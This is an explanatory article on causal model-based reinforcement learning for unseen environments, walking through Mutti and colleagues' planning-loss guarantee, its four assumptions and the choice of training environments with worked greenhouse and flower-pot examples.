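# Causal model-based reinforcement learning for unseen environments: the method, its guarantee and its assumptions

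## The problem of acting well in an environment never visited

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program) tries actions, observes what follows and learns which choices bring the most reward. Classical research trained and tested the agent in the same environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted that common benchmarks, including Atari games, still worked this way, and that the resulting agents did badly when an environment changed even slightly.

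In causal model-based reinforcement learning for unseen environments, an agent practises in a few environments, learns the cause-and-effect relations shared by the whole family they belong to, and uses these relations to plan in a member of the family it has never entered. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* that, under certain assumptions, such a plan is close to optimal, up to an error that more practice cannot remove.

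### States, policies and plans

Formally, an environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A task is an environment paired with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. Each task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a multi-step decision problem.

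Suppose someone looks after a pot plant. Each morning the soil is dry or moist and the leaves are wilted or firm, which makes four states, and the owner can water or not. After watering, the soil is moist the next morning with probability 0.9. Without watering, moist soil stays moist with probability 0.5 and dry soil stays dry. The leaves are firm tomorrow with probability 0.9 if the soil is moist today and 0.2 if it is dry today. Each day with firm leaves earns a reward of 1.

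A policy is a rule that gives, for every state and step, the probability of taking each action. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the value of a policy, V, is the expected sum of rewards over those steps. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy without touching the plant, by working backwards from the last day. On that day only the day's own reward matters. On any earlier day h, the best value of a state s is

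V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose H is 3 and the plant starts with dry soil and firm leaves. Day one earns a reward of 1 whatever the owner does. Day two earns 0.2 on average, because the soil was dry the day before. Watering on day one makes the soil moist on day two with probability 0.9, so the leaves are firm on day three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Without watering on day one, that probability is 0.2. The best policy therefore has an expected total reward of 1 + 0.2 + 0.83 = 2.03, compared with 1.4 for never watering. Watering on day two or three adds no reward, because it can affect the leaves only after day three.

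This is model-based planning, in which the agent first obtains a model of the transitions and then computes a policy from it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) describes model-free methods as compressing future rewards directly into a value function or a policy. A model of transitions contains no rewards, so it can be reused for tasks with different rewards.

### Features, dependencies and causes

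The plant's four states are combinations of two features, soil and leaves. Describing states and actions by vectors of features lets us ask which of today's features affect each of tomorrow's. Tomorrow's soil depends on today's soil and on watering, while tomorrow's leaves depend only on today's soil. These dependencies form a graph with three arrows, each running from today to tomorrow. A node's parents are the features with arrows pointing to it.

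A Bayesian network is such a graph together with the probabilities of each feature given its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole next state:

P(soil′, leaves′ | soil, leaves, water) = P(soil′ | soil, water) × P(leaves′ | soil).

A full table for this example needs 24 free numbers, three for each of the eight combinations of state and action, to fix the odds of the four next states. The network needs six, four for the soil and two for the leaves. With 20 features that each take two values, the full table has about a trillion entries for every action, while a network with two parents per feature needs 80 numbers. Kirk and colleagues thought that exploiting such structure, where an environment has it, would probably allow better generalisation guarantees.

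So far the arrows need only express prediction. Calling them causal adds the claim that the probabilities describe what happens when someone intervenes to set a feature, and not just which features tend to occur together. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter with the example of a small clinic. Patients have an age U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients with U of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ, with Δ set here to 0.1. In the clinic's records nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients get it, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. If treatments were assigned without regard to age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment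 1. A policy based on the records would therefore choose treatment 1, the worse treatment, even though the records are accurate and good for prediction.

A planner needs the probabilities that hold when it chooses the actions itself. Mutti and colleagues let the agent set the state and action before each draw of practice data, which removes the clinic's difficulty. They also use "causal" more narrowly than Bareinboim and colleagues do, counting a dependency as causal only if it is present in every environment of the family. If caffeine changes some people's weight but not others', the link from caffeine to weight is not causal in this sense.

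Even a correct causal graph shows only which features can matter, not the size or sign of their effects. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if Δ had the opposite sign in the clinic, so that treatment 1 cured 50% instead of 30%, the best treatment would change even though the graph stayed the same.

Quantifying how much two probability distributions differ requires a measure of distance between them. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Suppose that after a day of moist soil the leaves are firm with probability 0.9 in a bright room and 0.7 in a dark one. The distance between the two distributions is |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.4. The L1 distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is useful for planning because it limits the error in expected reward that a wrong model can cause.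 For any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the next state, the expected rewards under two distributions differ by at most half their L1 distance, which is 0.2 in this example.

### New rewards and new environments

An agent can face a new goal or a new environment. If the plant's owner wants dry soil by Friday because the plant has to travel in a box, only the reward changes and the transitions stay the same. The environment itself is new when the owner moves to a hotter flat where soil dries faster.

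Much recent work on zero-shot reinforcement learning deals with new rewards in a familiar environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes agents known as behavioural foundation models, which train without rewards in one fixed environment and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a broad range of reward functions without further learning or planning.

That practice does not carry over by itself. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained a leading method of this type in grid worlds whose walls and doors change position between episodes. The method found the best route to the goal when trained on a single layout, but training on a mixture produced a policy that was suboptimal in every layout, including the ones it had trained on. This happens because the method averages its forecast of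 future states over all the layouts in the data. Their remedy gives the agent a short recording of transitions from the test environment, which it uses to infer what kind of environment it is in. This works, but a strictly zero-shot agent would not have that recording, if zero-shot means no interaction with the test environment before acting in it.

Jeen's experiments on changed dynamics also cover two degrees of novelty. Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at the usual values, which lie within the training range, and at double the usual values, which lie outside it. Agents with a memory of recent steps did better than agents without one, presumably because the first few steps in a new body reveal something about its dynamics.

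Mutti and colleagues require the agent to produce a good policy for any environment in the family and any given reward function, with no further interaction. Exploring each environment separately would work for a small family, but the amount of exploration needed grows in proportion to the number of environments, and the family may be infinite.

### When the best actions are opposed

An agent acts well in a test environment if its planning loss there is small. The planning loss is the value of the best policy in that environment minus the value of the policy the agent uses. Mutti and colleagues want this loss to be small in each environment of the family, whereas much of the literature considers only average performance. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, an agent typically trains on 200 levels of a game, and its score is then averaged over the full range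 of levels. This average can be high even if the agent fails completely in a few environments. Such failures may be tolerable in a video game, but they are less so in medicine, where, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, each patient is in effect a different environment.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of near-optimal policy. A policy is near-optimal "in expectation" if its average value over the environments is close to the best average that any single policy can reach. It is near-optimal "in instance" if its planning loss, measured against the best policy for each environment, is small on average. The second condition is still weaker than what Mutti and colleagues want, because a large loss in a rare environment barely changes the average. Even so, it cannot be guaranteed in general, as an example with two flower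 pots shows.

Two drooping plants sit in pots that look the same, but only one pot has a drainage hole. The plant in the drained pot is thirsty, so it will be firm tomorrow if watered and wilt if left alone. The plant in the sealed pot is waterlogged, so it will wilt if watered and be firm tomorrow if left alone. The reward is 1 if the plant is firm tomorrow and 0 otherwise, so the best policy for each pot gets 1. An agent that can't tell the pots apart must water with the same probability q in both, which gives it an expected reward of q in the drained pot and 1 − q in the sealed one. It therefore falls short of the best policy by 1 − q in the drained pot and q in the sealed one. These losses add up to 1, so the agent must lose at least ½ in one of the pots.

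| Policy | Loss, drained pot | Loss, sealed pot | Average loss, pots equally common | Average loss, 80% drained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Never water | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If pots with a hole and sealed pots are equally common, every policy has an average value of ½. Every policy is therefore optimal in expectation, but falls ½ short, on average, of the best policy for each pot. If 80% of pots have a hole, "always water" is the best single policy and falls only 0.2 short on average, but it kills every plant in a sealed pot.

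Ye and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 generalizes this. There is a set of environments for which, given any probabilities that are all above zero, every policy's average loss exceeds some fixed positive number. Their proof uses M environments with a single state, a single step and M actions, where action i gives a reward of 1 in environment i and 0 elsewhere. If environment i has probability p_i and the policy takes action i with probability q_i, the average value is the sum of the products p_i q_i, which cannot exceed the largest p_i. The average loss is therefore at least 1 − max p_i. This bound is ½ for two equally likely environments and (M − 1)/M for M of them, which approaches a total loss as M grows. At least one environment must have a loss as large as the average, so no policy can be near-optimal in every environment either.

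In their version of the proof, Ye and colleagues put the conflict in the rewards. In the problem Mutti and colleagues pose, the agent receives the reward function in advance, so it could read the right action from those rewards. The example with the pots therefore puts the conflict in the transitions, and the arithmetic is the same.

More practice does not help, because the bound covers every policy, including one computed by an agent that knows both pots perfectly and how common each is. Even that agent does not know which pot is in front of it. Memory would help only if the episode were longer. An agent that could water a little, look again the next day and change course might recover most of the loss, but in the example the first action determines the outcome. Ye and colleagues conclude that one must either let the agent interact with the test environment or settle for near-optimality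 in expectation, and they give algorithms for both. They also leave open a third option, which is to use special knowledge about how the environments are built, since the impossibility holds only without such knowledge.

It is not obvious what that knowledge should be. A shared graph is not enough. The two pots have identical graphs, because in both of them tomorrow's leaves depend only on watering, but their probability distributions are at L1 distance 2, the maximum possible. Pots can also have opposite best actions without a wrong choice mattering much. Suppose that watering revives the plant with probability 0.52 in one pot and 0.48 in the other, while leaving it alone revives it with probability 0.5 in both. The best actions are still opposite, but an agent that picks the wrong one lowers the chance of revival by only 0.02.

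A plan made in advance can work in an environment never visited if its dynamics are close enough to those of known environments; a shared causal graph alone is not enough. Mutti and colleagues have in mind something like the laws of motion, which hold in air, under water and on planets with different gravity, even though objects move differently in each. Their method uses four assumptions to set out what a family of environments must share, and how closely, for such a plan to work in any of them.

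## The family of environments, the assumptions and the guarantee

Mutti and colleagues start from a finite or infinite family of environments in which the agent may find itself. The environments share the same states, actions and starting-state probabilities μ, and differ only in their transition probabilities. A state is a list of d_S features, an action is a list of d_A features, and each feature takes one of n values. X denotes all the features of the current state and action together, and Y denotes the features of the next state. P_i(Y | X) then completely describes how environment i behaves.

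Requiring all environments in the family to have identical states already limits which environments can belong to it. A planet with weaker gravity can be in the same family as the Earth, but a planet where some further feature matters can be included only if every other member's description also contains that feature.

### A family of greenhouses

The example from here on is a version of the pot plant with simpler dynamics. In a greenhouse, the soil is wet (W = 1) or dry (W = 0), the plant is healthy (G = 1) or not (G = 0), and each day the agent waters (A = 1) or does not (A = 0). So d_S = 2, d_A = 1 and n = 2. Primes mark tomorrow's values. Whether the soil is wet or dry today, it is wet tomorrow with probability 0.9 if the agent waters and 0.2 if it does not. The plant is healthy tomorrow with probability 0.8 if the soil is wet today and 0.3 if it is dry. The agent earns a reward of 1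 for each day the plant is healthy, and the horizon H is 5 days.

These probabilities are the shared dynamics. Individual greenhouses differ from them only in that watering also affects the plant directly, perhaps because wet leaves help in a hot greenhouse and cause mould in a damp one. In a greenhouse where this direct effect has strength c, the chance of a healthy plant tomorrow is c above the shared value if the agent waters and c below it if not. The family contains every greenhouse with c from −0.05 to 0.05, so it is infinite. The agent practises in three of them: environment 1 (c = 0.05), environment 2 (c = −0.05) and environment 3 (c = 0).

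| Chance of a healthy plant tomorrow | Shared dynamics | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil wet, agent waters | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Soil wet, agent does not water | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Soil dry, agent waters | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Soil dry, agent does not water | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

### The shared graph and the shared dynamics

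Each environment has its own dependency graph G_i. It contains an arrow from a current feature X[z] to a next-state feature Y[j] exactly when Y[j] is conditionally dependent on X[z]. Arrows run only from today to tomorrow, never between two features of the same day. The shared graph is the intersection of these graphs over the whole family:

G = G_1 ∩ G_2 ∩ G_3 ∩ …

Every greenhouse with c other than 0 has three arrows: from watering to soil, from soil to plant, and from watering to plant. The greenhouse with c = 0 lacks the arrow from watering to plant, and so the shared graph has only the other two. (In the example the letter G alone always means the plant's health; the shared graph goes by its name.)

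Mutti and colleagues then write the dynamics of each environment as a product,

P_i(Y | X) = P_G(Y | X) · F_i(Y | X),

where P_G stands for the shared dynamics and F_i for the corrections peculiar to environment i. The corrections are plain numbers, and they need not form a probability distribution. In environment 1, with wet soil and watering, the correction for a healthy plant is 0.85/0.80 = 1.0625 and the correction for an unhealthy one is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

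Taken alone, this equation assumes next to nothing. One can always set P_G to 1 everywhere and let F_i carry the whole of the dynamics, as Mutti and colleagues themselves remark in a footnote. The equation acquires content from two further demands: P_G must be a Bayesian network on the shared graph, and it must lie close to the true dynamics of every environment. Being a Bayesian network on the shared graph means that P_G has the form

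P_G(Y | X) = P_1(Y[1] | X[Z_1]) × … × P_{d_S}(Y[d_S] | X[Z_{d_S}]),

where Z_j lists the parents of feature j in the shared graph. For the greenhouses this is

P_G(W′, G′ | W, G, A) = P(W′ | A) × P(G′ | W).

If the soil is wet and the agent waters, the shared dynamics give a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that the soil will be wet and the plant healthy tomorrow. The true probability in environment 1 is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The shared graph and dynamics stay the same at every step of an episode.

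### The four numbered assumptions

Z-sparsity limits the number of parents in the shared graph:

|Z_j| ≤ Z for every next-state feature j.

In the greenhouses, tomorrow's soil has one parent, watering, and tomorrow's plant has one parent, today's soil, so Z = 1. Limiting the number of parents matters because the agent must learn a separate distribution for every combination of parent values, and Z parents with n values each have n^Z combinations. With two-valued features, a feature with one parent needs 2 distributions, while a feature with ten needs 1,024.

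λ-sufficiency is the demand for closeness:

sup over X of ‖P_G(· | X) − P_i(· | X)‖₁ ≤ λ for every environment i in the family.

For every state, action and environment, the L1 distance between the next-state distribution under the shared dynamics and the true one must be at most λ. The smallest λ for which this holds is the residual. We can check this in environment 1 by returning to the example of wet soil and watering and listing the four possible next states.

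| Next state | Shared dynamics | Environment 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, healthy | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.045 |
| Wet, unhealthy | 0.180 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Dry, healthy | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Dry, unhealthy | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The differences add up to 0.1. Every other combination of state and action gives the same total, because the chance of a healthy plant always changes by 0.05 and the soil's distribution does not change. A greenhouse of strength c is at distance 2|c| from the shared dynamics. This distance is at most 0.1 across the family, so λ = 0.1.

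This assumption rules out the trivial choice P_G = 1, which is at distance 3 from any distribution over four next states. It also limits how far apart the environments in the family can be, because two environments that are each within λ of the shared dynamics are within 2λ of each other. Environments 1 and 2 are exactly 0.2 apart.

Mutti and colleagues let λ run from 0 to 1 and describe λ = 1 as the absence of shared structure, although the L1 distance, as they define it, goes up to 2. The drained and the sealed flower pot are an example of λ = 1. They are at distance 2 from each other, so the best shared dynamics are halfway between them, at distance 1 from each, and give the plant an even chance of revival whether or not anyone waters it. The two pots still have the same graph, so it would be more accurate to say that at λ = 1 the shared dynamics may be useless for choosing an action.

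Sparsity and sufficiency describe the family. The agent, however, sees only M training environments, and it can learn about the family from them only if they represent it properly. Diversity requires that the training environments have no dependency in common beyond those common to the family:

G_1 ∩ … ∩ G_M = G.

Environments 1 and 2 each have three arrows, environment 3 has two, and the intersection of all three graphs is the shared graph, so diversity holds. Without environment 3, diversity would fail because the intersection would include the arrow from watering to plant, which is absent at c = 0. More data from environments 1 and 2 would not correct this mistake, because the arrow is real in both. Adding an environment can remove arrows from an intersection but cannot add any, so if the agent has learned each individual graph correctly, a training set that lacks diversity can only produce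 too many shared arrows, never too few.

Evenness requires the corrections to average out over the training environments, with equal weight on each:

(1/M) · [F_1(Y[j] | X) + … + F_M(Y[j] | X)] = 1 for every next-state feature j.

The corrections here apply to each feature separately. Multiplying both sides by the shared probability of a feature shows that its shared dynamics are the simple average of its dynamics in the training environments. With wet soil and watering, the corrections for a healthy plant are 1.0625, 0.9375 and 1, which average 1, and those for an unhealthy plant are 0.75, 1.25 and 1, which also average 1. The plant's corrections average 1 for the other combinations too, since p + 0.05, p − 0.05 and p average p for any p, and the soil needs no correction in any environment.

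Neither condition implies the other. Environments 1 and 2 alone are even but not diverse. Environments 1 and 3 alone are diverse but not even, because their corrections for a healthy plant on wet soil after watering average 1.03125. Mutti and colleagues assume that the training set has both properties "by design" and leave finding such a set to future work.

### Two meanings of "causal"

For Mutti and colleagues, "causal" means present in every environment of the family. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Invariance Discovery for Systematic Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and "invariance" is arguably the better word. The more usual sense of "causal" is interventionist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention that changes X also changes Y while further interventions hold every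 other variable in the system fixed.

In environment 1, if the soil stays wet, switching from not watering to watering raises the chance of a healthy plant tomorrow from 0.75 to 0.85, so watering is a direct cause of the plant's health. It is also a direct cause in environment 2, where it harms the plant. However, the arrow from watering to plant is not in the shared graph, so Mutti and colleagues would not call it causal.

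Such local effects are causal, not mere correlations. Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that a conditional probability equals the effect of an intervention whenever the learner observes all the direct causes of the action. The clinic's records did not meet this condition because they left out the patients' ages. A sampler meets it because the agent itself sets the soil, the plant and the watering before each draw. The arrow from watering to plant in environment 1 is therefore as causal, in the interventionist sense, as the arrow from soil to plant.

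The two senses also differ in what they depend on. Whether watering directly affects the plant in environment 1 depends only on that greenhouse, while whether the arrow belongs to the shared graph depends on which other greenhouses are in the family. Removing the greenhouse with c = 0 makes the arrow from watering to plant causal in the sense of Mutti and colleagues, even though the remaining greenhouses are unchanged. Adding a greenhouse with a broken tap means the arrow from watering to soil is no longer causal in that sense for any greenhouse in the family.

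A body of work connects invariance with intervention, but it relies on a condition that the greenhouses violate. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) explains that, in a causal graph, the distribution of a variable given its parents stays the same when someone intervenes on those parents. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) proves that the direct causes of a variable pass a corresponding test across environments, under a condition on how the environments differ, but does not establish whether other sets of variables pass it too. The usual condition is modularity, which *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) defines to mean that environments may interfere with the causes of the target variable but not alter the mechanism by which those causes produce it.

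Greenhouses of different strengths differ in that mechanism. Given wet soil and watering, the chance of a healthy plant is 0.85 in environment 1 and 0.75 in environment 2. Requiring modularity for every feature would not restore the connection, because the mechanisms of the features fully determine the transition probabilities in a fully observed environment. If no environment altered any of them, all the environments in the family would be identical. The residual λ can therefore be read as a measure of how far the environments depart from modularity. Every environment must have the arrows of the shared graph, but the probabilities attached to them need to agree only approximately.

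*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) defines a causal Bayesian network as a Bayesian network with the rule that an intervention replaces the probabilities of the variable being set and leaves all the others alone. This rule is part of the model, and someone still has to decide which operations in the world count as setting a variable. If people accept an operation as "setting the soil to wet" only when the results agree with the model's prediction, then no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive data. The sampler settles the question by stipulation, since it lets the agent set each feature to any value, but in a real greenhouse it would be hard to wet the soil on a day without watering.

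### Conditions outside the numbered list

The guarantee rests on several conditions besides the four assumptions, and some of them are at least as demanding.

- The agent must know the features, and they must be discrete. Any finite environment fits this format if every state and every action gets its own yes/no feature, but the four states of a greenhouse would then need four features instead of two, and the simple graph would be lost. Mutti and colleagues treat the problem of learning features from raw observations as a separate one.
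- The agent must have a sampler for each training environment. Ordinary experience arrives in sequence, so an agent without a sampler that wanted to study an unhealthy plant on wet soil would have to wait for one or bring it about. Mutti and colleagues expect similar results for recorded data, if the record covers enough combinations of states and actions.
- The agent must have a planning oracle, meaning a procedure that returns the best policy for any given model and reward. For a greenhouse, working backwards from the last day over four states is enough. Twenty two-valued features make 1,048,576 states, and the theorem counts draws of practice data, not hours of computing. An approximate planner can replace the oracle, at the price of an extra error.
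- The dynamics of the test environment must themselves be a product over next-state features, each with at most 2Z parents in that environment's own graph. In environment 1 the plant has two parents, soil and watering, which is exactly the limit for Z = 1. If today's health also had a slight influence on tomorrow's, the environment would exceed the limit even though λ might hardly change.

Mutti and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for environments without the product form. It uses the numbers of states and actions, S and A, instead of the features, and its error term is 2λSAH³.

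### The guarantee

Choose an error ε greater than 0 and a probability of failure δ between 0 and 1. The agent practises in the training environments and arrives at an estimate of the shared dynamics. It then receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and the planning oracle computes the policy π̂ that would be best if the estimate were the true dynamics of the test environment. Theorem 4.3 of Mutti and colleagues states that, for any environment i in the family and any such reward function,

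Pr( V*_i − V_i^π̂ ≥ ε_λ + ε ) ≤ δ, where ε_λ = 2λH³ · d_S · n^(2Z+1).

The difference between the two values is the planning loss in environment i. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is smaller than the sum of two errors, which have different origins.

The error ε comes from imperfect knowledge of the shared dynamics, and practice can make it as small as one likes. The theorem requires an estimate within L1 distance ε′ = ε/(2H³n^(Z+1)) of the true shared dynamics. In the greenhouses the divisor is 2 × 125 × 4 = 1,000, so to keep ε at half a healthy day the agent must estimate the shared dynamics to within 0.0005. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of draws this takes grows as

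M · H⁶ · d_S³ · Z² · n^(5Z+3) / ε²,

and halving ε therefore means about four times as many draws.

The error ε_λ comes from the difference between the shared dynamics and those of the test environment. It does not depend on ε or the number of draws, and it would remain even if the agent knew the shared dynamics exactly. Mutti and colleagues call it "unavoidable" and say that only interaction with the test environment could overcome it. The flower pot example partly supports this, since it shows that some loss of this kind is inevitable in some families. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, with no proof that the loss ever gets that large. In the greenhouse example, the formula gives ε_λ = 400, although the total reward over five days is at most 5.

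Mutti and colleagues originally wanted a planning loss below any chosen ε. The theorem guarantees this only when λ is 0, so they call their answer "partially positive".

The probability δ accounts only for unlucky practice draws. Whether the estimate ends up close to the shared dynamics does not depend on the greenhouse in which the agent is later placed or on the reward it receives there. If the estimate is close, the guarantee therefore holds for every environment in the family and every reward function at once, including rare environments where an average would hide poor performance. The number of draws depends on M, the number of training environments, and not on the size of the family, so an infinite family needs no more practice than a small one if the same M environments are diverse and even for both.

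## Choosing the training environments and collecting data

Before the agent can learn, someone has to choose the M training environments and decide how to collect transitions in them. In practice, diversity, evenness and a sampler each involve a trade-off.

### How many environments diversity takes

Diversity requires every non-universal dependency to be missing from at least one training environment. One environment can rule out many dependencies. The greenhouse with c = 0 would be a diverse training set on its own.

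Usually nobody knows beforehand which environments lack which dependencies, so the obvious approach is to draw environments at random. Mutti and colleagues don't say how many draws this takes, but a rule is easy to derive (the derivation is worked in this text). Suppose that E dependencies are present in some members of the family but not in all, and that each is absent from a randomly drawn environment with probability at least p. The probability that a given dependency is present in all M environments is then at most (1 − p)^M, and the probability that this happens to any of the E dependencies is at most E(1 − p)^M. To keep this below δ, the agent needs

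M ≥ ln(E/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

For E = 20, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 16.8, so 17 environments suffice. The environments must be drawn independently, but the dependencies within an environment need not be independent. This δ is in addition to the theorem's own probability of failure.

| Non-universal dependencies (E) | Probability of absence (p) | Environments needed (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
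| 20 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 117 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 597 |

The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of dependencies, but it is large when almost every environment has a particular dependency. The greenhouses are an extreme case. If the agent draws c uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, it has no chance of drawing exactly 0, so p = 0 and no number of draws is enough. Mutti and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only for dependencies above a certain strength. If the agent counts any effect with |c| below 0.01 as absent, p rises to 0.2 and 14 greenhouses are enough for this one arrow.

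For the related problem of training classifiers to ignore d_s misleading features, *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves for a linear model that a number of environments proportional to log d_s is enough. The method in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) needs ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments for k classes, which is 11 for 20 misleading features and two classes. This number grows linearly with d_s because each additional environment reveals at most k new directions in the space of misleading features, whereas a single greenhouse can eliminate any number of arrows.

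Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two others can be enough to identify a causal graph of any size. By contrast, the best theory for experiments that fix variables outright requires more experiments as the number of variables grows, according to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025). Montagna and Locatello's result cannot replace the rule above, because it assumes that all environments have the same mechanisms and differ only in the noise acting on each variable, while greenhouses with different c differ in a mechanism. They also use the extra environments to find the direction of the arrows, which Mutti and colleagues already know from the order of time.

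### What a lopsided selection does

Evenness requires the plain average of the training dynamics to equal the shared dynamics. As an example where this fails, suppose watering has no direct effect on the plant in any greenhouse, but the greenhouses differ in light. Light changes the chance of a healthy plant by b, which is between −0.05 and 0.05 and doesn't depend on the soil or the agent's action. The agent practises in two bright greenhouses (b = 0.05) and one ordinary one (b = 0).

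On wet soil the chance of a healthy plant is 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80 in the three greenhouses, which averages 0.833 instead of the shared 0.80. With 100 draws the random error is about 0.037, so the shift is hard to notice. With a million draws the random error is below 0.0004, so the estimate is very close to 0.833 rather than 0.80. If the agent moves to a dim greenhouse (b = −0.05), where the true chance is 0.75, its model is off by 0.083, compared with 0.05 if it had learned the shared value.

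A lopsided selection of training environments can shift the estimated distribution of any one feature by at most λ, because each environment is within λ of the shared dynamics and so their average is too. In a simulation with three artificial people as training environments, Mutti and colleagues found that the L1 error of the estimate levelled off near 0.05 instead of falling to zero, which they attributed to a slightly uneven training set.

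Random selection makes a training set roughly even, but the evenness improves slowly as greenhouses are added. If the agent draws b uniformly from its range, the average over M greenhouses is typically about 0.029/√M away from zero. For 17 greenhouses that is 0.007, or 0.014 in L1 distance. Reducing the L1 distance to the 0.0005 that the theorem requires for an ε of half a healthy day would take about 13,300 randomly selected greenhouses. Diversity is therefore the easier of the two conditions to meet by random selection, as long as p is not tiny.

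The harm from an uneven set can also depend on how the agent collects its data. Environments 1 and 3 of the original family (c = 0.05 and c = 0) are diverse but not even. Averaged over the two, the chance of a healthy plant on wet soil is 0.825 with watering and 0.775 without. Because the shared graph has no arrow from watering to plant, the agent pools draws with and without watering. Its estimate is 0.80 if it watered in half of its draws, because the two errors cancel, but 0.82 if it watered in 90% of them. With all three environments, the estimate would be 0.80 in both cases.

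### Sampler, exploration or existing records

An agent with a sampler can try all eight combinations of state and action equally often.

Mutti and colleagues also prove that passive observation is enough to identify the shared graph, since the direction of the arrows is already known. But the data must still contain the right variation. Suppose a gardener waters exactly when the soil is dry, so the records contain only wet, unwatered days and dry, watered days. The plant is healthy after 80% of the wet days and 30% of the dry days. These figures fit a greenhouse where wet soil helps the plant and watering has no direct effect, but they fit equally well a greenhouse where watering harms the plant and the soil makes no difference. More records from the same gardener would not show which is correct, because watering would still always coincide with dry soil.

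An agent that can act freely but has no sampler has to reach the states it wants to study. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this in a single environment when the reward is not yet known. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded transitions alone.

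Some states are hard to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if at least one policy has more than a small threshold probability of reaching it at that step. The procedure can ignore the other states, because no policy visits them often enough to gain or lose much reward there.

1. For each state and step, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that get there.
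2. The agent changes these policies so that they act at random once they arrive, which ensures that it tries every action.
3. It puts all the policies in one pool, picks one at random for each episode and records what happens.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and plans with them once it has the reward.

Under the coverage condition, the probability that a recorded episode contains a given significant state and action at a given step is at least 1/(2SAH) times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. In a greenhouse with S = 4, A = 2 and H = 5, this fraction is 1/80. If some policy can produce wet soil, a healthy plant and watering on day three with probability 0.6, then on average at least 0.75% of the recorded episodes will contain that combination on that day.

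This is enough for planning in the environment where the agent explored, but it may not be enough for another environment, because a state that is almost unreachable in all the training environments may be common in the test environment. Environments 1 and 2 are at L1 distance 0.2, so the gap between their probabilities of being in a given state can grow by up to 0.1 per transition, reaching up to 0.4 by day five. The theorem of Mutti and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming an accurate estimate for every state and action. Jin and colleagues point out that exploration cannot provide such estimates for states the agent hardly ever reaches, so the theorem does not directly apply to trajectories collected by exploration.

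With a fixed dataset, the agent has no control over what data is collected, so we have to assume that whoever collected it achieved adequate coverage. Mutti and colleagues do not specify the coverage required, but their method seems to need three things. Every combination of parent values must occur often enough in each training environment. Features that might be parents must vary separately, unlike the gardener's soil and watering. And each record must be labelled with its environment, since the agent has to build one graph per environment before intersecting them.

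The first of these is a much weaker demand than covering all states, because each feature has only a few parents.

### When sharing pays

Exploring every environment in the family separately avoids the error from the residual. Whether sharing is still worth it depends on the size of the family, U.

Jin and colleagues proved that reward-free exploration of one environment takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² trajectories. That is S times as many as for a reward known in advance, because an agent that must be ready for any reward needs to know the whole distribution over next states. Each trajectory has H transitions, so U environments take about U·H³·S²·A/ε² transitions. For environments without feature structure, Mutti and colleagues need at most on the order of M·H⁶·S⁴·A²/ε², if constants, logarithms and Z are left out. Sharing therefore needs fewer transitions when

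U > M · H³ · S² · A.

For M = 3, H = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, this is 3 × 1,000 × 100 × 4 = 1.2 million environments. For the greenhouses it is 12,000. The greenhouse family is infinite, so sharing is the better choice there.

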